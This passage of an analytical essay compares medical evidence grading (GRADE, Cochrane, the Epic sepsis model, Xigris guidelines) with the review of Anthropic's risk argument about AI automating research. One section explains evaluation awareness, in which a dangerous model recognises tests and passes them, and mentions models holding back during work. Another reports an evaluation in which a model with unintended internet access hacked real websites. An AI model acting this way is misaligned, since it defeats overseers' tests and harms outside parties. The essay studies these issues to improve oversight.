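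Staff also estimated in the survey that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. They said that it struggled to manage ambiguous week-long tasks and did not understand the organisation's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. These shortcomings are probably better evidence than the headline count, because other people can look for them in the model's work.

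### How METR rated the argument

METR began its review on 6 March. Anthropic gave it a private supplement that included the survey questions, details of the follow-up and some results from monitoring the pace of AI research. METR picked out the main claims in Anthropic's argument and rated them on adequacy of information, analytical rigour and agreement with the claim, the same three criteria it used in its sabotage review. It judged Anthropic's report on the first two, but considered evidence from any source when rating agreement.

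METR also labelled each of its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but leaves the key conclusion standing, and a critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion. A claim with no issues, or only minor ones, receives the rating "sufficient". METR found no critical issues. These are its ratings in the updated version of the review:

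| Claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate R&D in key fields and is not very close to doing so | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issue(s) | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating R&D is very low | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Agree |
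| The same would be true if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, it will need to write fuller risk reports | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

METR's headings closely match those that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets for outside reviews. Under the July 2026 version of that policy, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review if it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information. Otherwise, a review is optional unless the trust that helps oversee the company requests one. The survey was meant to measure a model's ability to automate AI research. If weak evidence led Anthropic to wrongly rule out that ability, the company might no longer be required to have outsiders check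 the evidence.

### METR's objections

Two of METR's four significant objections concern the argument as a whole. Anthropic assumed that automation would show up first in AI research, so a model that could not automate AI research would pose little risk in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it, for example by comparing models with human experts in several sciences. METR did not investigate the point deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

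METR also argued that the danger does not require full automation. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even if humans still chose the direction of research. A survey about replacing whole employees might not detect this.

The other two significant objections concern the survey. Its lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

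METR also doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, based on its randomised trials with software developers. In one trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. If Anthropic's staff also overrated AI, their doubts about Opus 4.6 would be more reassuring. But the trial tested a different judgement, and staff who had spent little time with a new model could just as easily have underestimated what it could do with better tools.

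METR classed the follow-up, the wording of the survey and the small sample as minor issues. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, a stricter set of safeguards that Anthropic would have needed if the model had crossed the threshold. In a bold opening statement, Anthropic told staff that their answers were one of the main inputs to the decision on whether those safeguards were needed. The label above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording might lead staff to understate what the model could do.

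As with the sabotage report, METR wrote two versions of its review and advised readers on its website to use the original. The original lists another significant issue, which is that Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. It also notes that the Risk Report dropped the word "modest" from the survey's description of the improvements in scaffolding, which made the result sound slightly stronger. METR removed both points from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct them. The update's summary therefore reports no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence, and readers can find a full account of the two points only in an appendix.

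### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR judged both whether the claim was true, for which it could use any evidence, and whether Anthropic's report gave readers enough reason to believe it. These are separate questions, so METR could answer them differently without contradicting itself. A guideline panel can similarly conclude that a drug works even though one trial of it was badly run, because better trials found the same effect.

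METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It had since measured the length of the software tasks that Opus 4.6 could complete, and it had seen early results on MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. The public had also used the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had privately shared further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this material useful but still needed outside evidence to accept that the risk was very low.

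The outside evidence varies in strength. METR's own tests measured the model's abilities fairly directly. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence, since a company that had automated much of its research might prefer not to disclose it. Much of the outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model in February, so METR's agreement in May does not show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for its confidence at the time.

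The outside evidence also affected METR's severity labels. METR wrote that without it, some of the significant issues could have become critical, depending on what else Anthropic could provide. So a flaw in the survey can receive a milder label because reviewers have learned from other sources that the conclusion is probably right. A reader who sees "significant issue(s)" next to "agree" might assume the survey was a reasonable basis for the claim, which METR explicitly denied. Two separate ratings, one for the developer's evidence and one for all the evidence, would avoid this confusion.

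### GRADE's criteria applied to the survey

Neither Anthropic nor METR used GRADE, so the following only illustrates how its criteria might apply to the survey. GRADE has no starting level for opinion. The closest match is probably observations without a comparison group, which would normally start at low certainty.

The survey has a clear risk of bias because Anthropic followed up only with the five of 16 respondents whose answers implied a more capable model. If those five misunderstood the question, some of the other eleven may have misunderstood it in the opposite direction, but nobody asked them. Anthropic could have sent the same clarification to all 16 and recorded their answers again. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges. The risk is greater because the wording was leading and all the respondents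 worked for the model's developer. METR counted the follow-up and the wording as separate minor issues, but GRADE reviewers would consider them together and could reasonably lower the rating by one level.

Indirectness is a more serious problem. Anthropic needed to know what the model could do but measured what people thought it could do. It asked about entry-level jobs at one AI company and drew a conclusion about research in every field. It asked about replacing whole employees, although replacing part of their work might be enough to speed up progress dangerously. Some respondents had used earlier versions of the model rather than the final one. Each of these inferences needs its own justification, which a larger survey with better wording would not provide.

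Sixteen people are too few for a precise result, so GRADE reviewers would also consider lowering the rating for imprecision. They could not check for inconsistency because there was only one survey. There is little sign of selective publication within the survey, since METR found Anthropic's summaries generally consistent with the private material, apart from the missing answer. On this reading, the survey provides very low certainty evidence. Its result could still be correct, but readers would have little reason to rely on it alone.

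### What zero out of 15 can show

Suppose that the 15 people who answered after the follow-up were a random sample of similar staff, and that a share p of all such staff would have put the chance at 50% or more. The probability that none of the 15 would do so is (1 − p)¹⁵. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

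The result is therefore compatible with up to about 18% of similar staff disagreeing. If the person who never directly answered would have disagreed, the count becomes one out of 16 and the bound rises to about 26%. The first round of answers gives a much higher estimate of 31% (five out of 16), with a 95% interval from about 11% to 59%.

The follow-up changed the result from 31% to zero, a larger change than any reasonable adjustment for one missing answer would make. Anthropic had good reasons to query some of the answers, but the headline figure depends almost entirely on whether it was right to accept the revised ones.

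The 18% is an upper limit on the share of staff who think Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, not the probability that it could, let alone the probability of catastrophe. If every respondent had privately put the chance of replacement at 45%, the survey would still have produced zero out of 15. A single yes might have come from one person who was wrong about the model.

With about 300 respondents and no yes answers, Anthropic could have shown that fewer than 1% of similar staff would answer yes. In a drug trial, a count of zero limits how often a reaction occurs, but Anthropic's employees were making predictions. They could all make the same mistake because they use the same tools, see the same internal results and talk to one another.

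### What other AI rating schemes measure

Several groups have proposed or published ratings for AI safety, but they rate different things. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) created STREAM, a standard for how developers report the results of safety tests. Its first version covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge and sets out what developers should disclose, such as how they built the test, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance and how they interpreted the scores.

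*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems (level 1) to continuous checking designed to withstand deception (level 4). Of these schemes, this one comes closest to GRADE's idea of certainty, because its levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. But a level applies to the whole audit, which might contain both well-supported and weak findings.

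Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria to assess the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, which describe how the companies will manage severe risks. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives letter grades to companies themselves. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, and the highest overall grade was a C+.

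| Scheme | What it grades | What a good result would say about a claim like Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Completeness of reporting | Readers have the details they need to assess the evidence |
| AI Assurance Levels | Depth of an audit | The auditors relied less on what the company told them |
| 65-criteria assessment | A company's safety framework | The company has a sound written process for managing the risk |
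| AI Safety Index | A company's conduct | The company is relatively careful in general |
| METR's scheme | The main claims in one risk argument | The evidence is clear, the reasoning holds up and METR agrees |

None of the first four rates how certain one can be of a single claim. A company could do well on completeness by reporting a poor survey in full, and a company with an excellent framework could still publish a badly supported claim. METR's scheme does examine single claims, but its "agree" and "uncertain" labels don't show degrees of confidence. In its table, METR marks "agree" for both a claim it found hard to support without outside evidence and a claim whose reasoning it did not criticize.

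### Where GRADE does not fit

A rating system like GRADE could fill that gap, but it would need substantial changes. It works best when researchers have counted outcomes in groups of people and can calculate a confidence interval around the result. Nobody can do this for a catastrophe that has not happened. Most AI safety claims would be rated very low, mainly because of indirectness, so the ratings would not distinguish careful arguments from careless ones. Some claims may deserve a higher rating. If a model repeatedly fails at simple parts of a task, one can be fairly confident that it cannot do the whole task, even without a trial.

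Counting incidents also works only if someone would have noticed them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, describes an evaluation in which a model had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review, after similar problems at OpenAI. Until then, these runs would have counted as evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

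A different difficulty arises when models recognise that they are being tested, which METR (2026) called evaluation awareness in its March review of the sabotage report. GRADE reviewers can lower a rating when a study's setting differs from real life, but they usually assume that the mismatch is the same whether or not the treatment works. With AI, the mismatch may depend on whether the model is dangerous. Tests of a harmless model can be accurate even if it recognises them, but a model with something to hide would behave well because it recognised them. Mowshowitz similarly argues that evaluation awareness undermines the tests much more if the model is dangerous.

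An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose reviewers initially think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A harmless model passes the test 99% of the time, and a dangerous one that does not recognise the test passes 10% of the time. A pass would then reduce the 10% to about 1%:

(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.011

If a dangerous model recognises the test nine times out of ten and always passes when it does, it will pass 91% of the time overall. A pass would then leave the chance of danger at about 9%, almost unchanged. The test and its result are the same in both cases, so reviewers need an estimate of how often a dangerous model would recognise the test to decide how far to lower the rating. Anthropic's survey partly avoids this problem because staff used the model for real work, though a model could also hold back during that work.

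AI evidence also goes out of date much faster than most medical evidence. When METR completed its review on 27 April, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic had repeated the survey for that model with 18 employees and no follow-up. One said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements to its scaffolding.

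Five out of 18 is 28%, slightly lower than the 31% in the first round for Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview was clearly better at research. In one outside test, it rediscovered four of five key insights from an unpublished project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The questions and participants may have differed between rounds, and samples this small could miss a real increase. Still, the survey does not seem to have picked up a large improvement in the model.

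Anthropic no longer treated the survey as its main evidence. It relied instead on its experience of using Mythos Preview daily and on a judgement by the executive responsible for its scaling policy. It conceded that the basis for this judgement was hard to make clear to outsiders. Anthropic also investigated early claims that the model had made major research contributions, and found that the contributions were smaller than they had first seemed or different in kind. The company admitted that it had checked only the positive claims, much as it had followed up only the higher answers in its first survey.

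In later assessments, Anthropic addressed one of METR's objections by considering faster progress as well as full automation. For Claude Mythos 5, it based its conclusion on extensive internal use and on finding no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. By August the company still judged that its models had not crossed the threshold but was less confident than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was also seeing signs that AI was speeding up research.

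Medical reviewers can add new trials of the same drug to the old ones, so their estimates usually become more precise over time. With AI, each new model may have abilities that the previous one lacked, so months of uneventful use of Opus 4.6 provide little assurance about its successors. METR recommended that Anthropic also track measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently it trains its models and how much it spends on different parts of AI research.

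## The Epic sepsis model and tests paid for by the maker

METR accepted Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 only because it had evidence from outside the company. US hospitals had very little outside evidence when they adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems released in 2018 as part of its medical records software. Sepsis is an extreme, organ-damaging reaction to infection, and about a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. Every 15 to 20 minutes, Epic's model calculates a score from 0 to 100 from the patient's record. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

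Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* traces that range to internal documents and to results Epic reported with researchers from other health systems.

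The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1.0. An AUC of 0.8 does not mean that the model is right about 80% of patients, and a hospital cannot work out from the AUC alone how many false alarms to expect.

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before the first independent test, which came from the University of Michigan. Karandeep Singh chaired a committee there that oversaw the health system's use of machine learning. In June 2021, Singh's team published results for 38,455 hospital stays, in 2,552 of which the patient developed sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the team found that:

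- The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%.
- It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709, or 67%.
- Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

If staff had examined patients every time the score passed 6, they would have needed to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours. Doctors were also catching many cases without the model's help, giving prompt antibiotics to 60% of the sepsis patients it missed.

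### How the definition and timing of sepsis changed the result

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis, not to a miscalculation by Epic. Epic had counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. Singh's team used clinical criteria closer to those of two federal agencies.

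Another study of the original model supports this explanation. The study identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range (cited in Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

Timing matters as much as the definition. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood cultures and antibiotics, and those orders go into the record that the model reads. The model can then give the patient a high score that adds nothing to what the doctors already know. Researchers call this label leakage. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured it by calculating the original model's accuracy over three periods, using data from 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital.

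| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In this group, 4.9% of stays involved sepsis, so the alerts in the last row were no more accurate than picking patients at random. Some decline was inevitable because a model has less data early in a stay. The last row may also understate the model's accuracy, because the researchers treated an order for a lactate blood test as a sign that doctors had recognised sepsis, and doctors order that test for other reasons too. Even so, the AUC for the same model at the same hospital ranged from better than Epic's claim to slightly worse than chance. A developer could publish only the first row, and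 the figure would be true but would leave out the decline.

Donna Tjandra, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that a model can appear to perform well on data collected after doctors suspect sepsis without helping them in practice.

Results from other tests of the original model also varied so widely that a hospital could not have predicted the model's performance there from a single AUC. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the model flagged 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's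 ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the researchers' configuration "hypothetical". Epic argued that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. In its view, a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, while ordinary doctors and nurses needed a higher one.

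But Michigan's own operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6 for the hospital's alerts, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the drop in the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

Epic's better argument was that the model might have helped some patients. It flagged 183 people with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, and Epic said doctors might otherwise have missed them. The researchers emphasized that they were only 7% of sepsis cases. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, so staff would have checked about 38 patients for each of the 183. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a check takes and how much earlier treatment helps, and the study measured neither.

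Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Five years later, Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study suggesting that the original model improved outcomes, a comparison of death rates before and after a hospital introduced the alerts. They warned that staff who look harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody receives better care.

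Epic rejected the charge of secrecy, saying that its customers could see the full formula and the accuracy figures. This access helped hospitals but not outside scientists, and some hospitals had a financial reason to keep using the model. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarises an investigation by the news outlet STAT, which found that Epic gave financial incentives to hospitals using its algorithms. Michigan was also a customer, so auditors would call its study a second-party assessment, though a buyer that wants to know whether a product works can still test it rigorously.

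### What tests of the second version found

Epic told reporters that it began work on a new model in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The Michigan results appeared four months later. The new version, released in November 2022, combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted formula. Epic trained it to predict sepsis under Sepsis-3, a widely used clinical definition, and hospitals can retrain it on data from their own past patients.

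This time independent researchers largely confirmed the company's figures. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. They found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, while Epic staff had reported 0.83 to 0.86 to them in a Microsoft Teams meeting. On the same patients, the original model's AUCs were 0.65 to 0.84. Counting only scores from before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis, the researchers still found AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90 for the new version. Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh had worked on the critical 2021 study, so a bias in Epic's favour seems unlikely.

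The hospitals were already using the new version's alerts, which could have inflated these results. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 criteria for identifying a case. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which is reassuring. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff at Mass General Brigham, a large health system in the northeastern US. They found an AUC of 0.89 over 198,494 encounters, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 in Epic's own tests. They suggested local training may explain why the model did as well there as in the company's tests.

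False alarms remained common. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that developed within the next 12 hours.

The headline figures still depended on how the researchers set up the tests:

- **Exclusions.** Epic advised ignoring scores from the first hour if a blood count was not yet available. Wong and colleagues followed this advice, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At Michigan, where the share was highest, the AUC of 0.82 describes only the other 70%.
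- **Patients.** About two thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits by people who then went home, and few of them had sepsis. Among those admitted from the emergency department, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.
- **Definition.** Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same encounters. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94.
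- **Timing.** Dutta and colleagues reported no significant loss of accuracy before treatment began. But under Sepsis-3, the AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test.

An editorial published with the 2021 study had warned that hospitals might be unable to check more complex models. Several large health systems did check the new version, but only after it had been available for years. Hospitals were also slow to act on evidence against the original. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

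### What the Cochrane review of sponsorship compared

The sepsis model is one product, and its developer's figures held up in one outside test but not in another. The broadest evidence on whether makers' studies favour their own products comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues. The review covers 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other funding. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that these papers included more than 8,000 trials in total.

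The table gives the review's main comparisons. A risk ratio above 1 means that the finding was more common in company-sponsored studies.

| Finding | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |

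If half of independently funded studies had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to match their results (risk ratio 0.83), which suggests that some of the favourable effect comes from how researchers interpret their data.

Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but their comparison cannot establish this because nobody assigns trials to sponsors at random. A company might mostly pay for large trials of drugs that did well in earlier studies, while public funders test treatments with less certain prospects. The company's trials would then succeed more often even if all of them were fair. Public funders might also ask harder questions, such as whether an expensive new drug beats a cheap old one. The review's "moderate" rating for results therefore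 looks too high, since a ratio of 1.27 is far too small to raise observational evidence above "low" under GRADE.

The review's search covered papers only up to early 2015. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* provides newer evidence from 409 industry-funded trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. This pattern matches the review's, but highly cited trials are not typical, and the comparison leaves out trials with no industry money.

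Sponsored studies do not always report larger effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, showed greater benefit when they had no industry funding. But 18 of the 19 sponsored studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others.

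### How a maker can shape a result without fraud

A company that designs a trial chooses what to compare its product with. *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (Sterne, 2013) uses rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, as its main example. Merck funded a large trial, VIGOR, that compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer stomach complications but five times the risk of a heart attack. The trial report suggested that naproxen might protect the heart. Of its 13 principal authors, 11 had financial ties to Merck and the other two worked there. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after about 80 million people had taken it.

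A later analysis found that high doses of two older painkillers, diclofenac and ibuprofen, also increased the risk of heart attacks and similar events, while naproxen did not. If Merck had compared rofecoxib with diclofenac, the two drugs might have looked equally safe for the heart, and doctors would have learned less about the danger even if every figure in the trial was accurate.

A rival drug given at too low a dose makes the new product look more effective, and one given at too high a dose causes more side effects, which makes the new product look easier to tolerate. A company can also choose which outcome to measure, such as a blood test that responds quickly to the drug, when patients care about survival. Epic's use of billing codes had a similar effect, although hospitals record those codes routinely and there is no sign that Epic chose them to make the model look better.

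The choice of patients also affects the results. Trials often exclude older people and those with several illnesses, who tend to have more side effects. Including many healthy people in a test of a prediction model makes it easier to separate the sick from the well, as the results from Mass General Brigham illustrate.

Finally, a company can choose which results to publish, and this causes the publication bias that GRADE reviewers look for. The Michigan team complained about "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Hospitals chose software using these documents, but other scientists could not examine them.

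### Why bias checklists can miss it

*The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* lists the five areas that reviewers check with Cochrane's standard checklist for randomised trials: randomisation, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, how the researchers measured the outcome and whether they selected which result to report. Reviewers do not check whether the comparison was useful or who paid for the trial. A company can therefore compare its treatment with a weak rival in a well-run trial and receive a low-risk rating.

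Lundh and colleagues found this pattern. Sponsored trials were no worse than others on randomisation, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes, and they more often had adequate blinding, meaning that patients or staff did not know who was receiving which treatment. But the finding on selective reporting is weak evidence. Sterne noted that reviewers often rate this item "unclear" and that their ratings are unreliable, so reviewers using the checklist may have missed a real difference.

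Reviews can have the same problem as trials. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Assessors judged three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies to be at high risk of bias, compared with 20 of the 23 without industry sponsorship, so the sponsored reviews looked no worse on that measure. But three of the four sponsored reviews had results that favoured sweeteners, and only one of the other 23 did. Four reviews are too few to show how large the difference is, but the risk-of-bias ratings clearly do not explain it.

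A panel using GRADE can rate evidence down for some of these problems, under indirectness, if the study's comparison or patients differ from those the panel asked about. This works only if the panel sets its question before looking at what the company chose to study.

### Should funding count as a risk of bias?

Lisa Bero, a co-author of the Cochrane review, argued that Cochrane's risk of bias tool should include funding as a standard item. Bero wrote that funding fits the definition of bias, that studies had measured its effect, and that the tool's existing items did not account for it. Bero also wrote that opponents assume reviewers can identify every mechanism of bias and measure it perfectly. Other researchers made similar proposals. *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* quotes one group who thought an item on conflicts of interest could capture forms of industry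 influence that the tool missed.

Jonathan Sterne, who helped develop the tool, disagreed. Company trials tend to have experienced staff and detailed procedures, and Sterne saw little evidence that their methods were worse or that fraud was more common. The main problems were unpublished trials, selectively reported outcomes and poorly chosen comparators. For the flu drug Tamiflu, Sterne argued that the bias lay in the combined analysis, which almost certainly left out negative trials, and that it made little sense to label the published trials as biased. Sterne wanted reviewers to state who had funded the evidence, search harder for missing results in trial registries and regulators' files, and compare all the available treatments at once.

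If a funding item led reviewers to rate every company trial as high-risk, they would usually have to lower the GRADE rating in fields where companies run most of the trials, however well those trials were run. Companies would then have less reason to run better trials. Reviewers also cannot tell from an average difference across thousands of studies how far, or even in which direction, a particular result is wrong.

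Sterne's approach demands much more of reviewers, many of whom skip even the simplest step, reporting who funded the studies they included. AMSTAR 2, a checklist for judging systematic reviews, includes this step, but *User experience of applying AMSTAR 2 to appraise systematic reviews* reports that the vast majority of reviewers do not take it. Sterne's approach also relies on registries and regulators' files. Tests of AI models have no close equivalent to these, and that includes benchmarks paid for by a developer, such as OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems.

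The two versions of the sepsis model support Sterne's side of the argument. Epic produced the original figures for both, so a funding item would have rated them the same, yet only the second version's figures held up. The versions differed in how Epic had defined sepsis and whether the model depended on doctors' own suspicions. Funding was a good reason to check those details, and hospitals could have asked about them before switching the model on.

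## The Surviving Sepsis Campaign and other guidelines with drug-company money

A company can shape the evidence by paying for a study, and it can also fund the organisation that judges the evidence or groups that organisation relies on. In the early 2000s the US drug company Eli Lilly sold Xigris, the only drug that US regulators had approved specifically for sepsis. Lilly paid for most of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, whose guideline recommended Xigris. Ten years after approval, Lilly withdrew the drug because a new trial had found no benefit.

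### One large trial and a divided vote

Xigris is a manufactured form of activated protein C, a substance in the blood that limits clotting and inflammation. As *The Emperor Has No Clothes* explains, doctors then thought uncontrolled inflammation drove sepsis, and patients short of protein C were more likely to die.

Lilly's main trial, PROWESS, compared Xigris with a placebo in 1,690 patients with severe sepsis. Within 28 days, 24.7% of the patients on Xigris died, compared with 30.8% of those on placebo. That is 61 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients (95% interval about 19 to 104). The main known harm was bleeding. During treatment, 2.4% of patients on Xigris bled seriously, compared with 1.0% on placebo, according to Eli Lilly's *In Response To A Letter To The Editor* (2006). If the survival benefit was real, it clearly outweighed the 14 extra serious bleeds per 1,000 patients.

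Critics doubted that it was real, mainly because the investigators had changed the trial's protocol partway through. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory panel split evenly on whether the drug needed a second trial before approval. The FDA approved it anyway in 2001, as European regulators did later, but only for patients at high risk of death. Both asked for more trials. *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Industry* points out that no trial had set out to test the drug in that high-risk group.

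Many doctors were unconvinced. Treatment cost $8,000 per patient. Lilly had hoped for sales of at least $1 billion a year, but after five years sales were about $200 million, according to KPBS's *Lilly Promoted Drug Under False Pretenses* (2006).

### Lilly's marketing plan

Three doctors at the US National Institutes of Health, Peter Eichacker, Charles Natanson and Robert Danner, described what Lilly did next in *Surviving sepsis* (2006), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Health Care Renewal's *The Latest Stealth Marketing Story* (2006) reproduces much of it. In 2002, they wrote, Lilly hired a public relations firm, Belsito and Company, and adopted a plan with three parts:

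- Lilly would market the drug to doctors and the medical press.
- Belsito would spread the word that hospitals were rationing Xigris because of its price, which forced doctors to decide who would live. Lilly gave $1.8 million to a group of doctors and ethicists, who formed a task force on rationing in intensive care.
- The Surviving Sepsis Campaign would raise awareness of sepsis and build support for treatment guidelines.

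The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, the US-based Society of Critical Care Medicine and the International Sepsis Forum ran the campaign. Its first phase, a declaration in Barcelona and a media campaign, cost about €553,000, of which Lilly paid 94%. The second phase, which produced the guideline, cost about €125,000, of which Lilly paid 90%. The 44 experts on the guideline committee gave their time for free. In March 2004 they published 46 recommendations, including one to use Xigris in patients at high risk of death who had no particular risk of bleeding.

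In the third phase, the campaign turned some of the recommendations into "bundles", short lists of steps for hospitals to carry out and measure. One bundle included Xigris. Lilly paid for workshops to promote the bundles, and the campaign lobbied state governments to adopt them. Danner told KPBS that drug companies would have even more reason to influence guidelines if doctors' pay came to depend on following them.

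### Why the new drug got a better grade than antibiotics

The 2004 committee graded each recommendation from A to E by the type of study behind it, and only randomised trials could earn an A, B or C. Xigris had been tested in a large randomised trial, but prompt antibiotics had not, because no doctor would withhold them from patients with sepsis for a trial. When the committee revised the guideline in 2008, it used GRADE instead.

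| Recommendation | 2004 grade | 2008 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Xigris for adults at high risk of death | B | Weak, moderate certainty (low after surgery) |
| Antibiotics within an hour for septic shock | E | Strong, moderate certainty |
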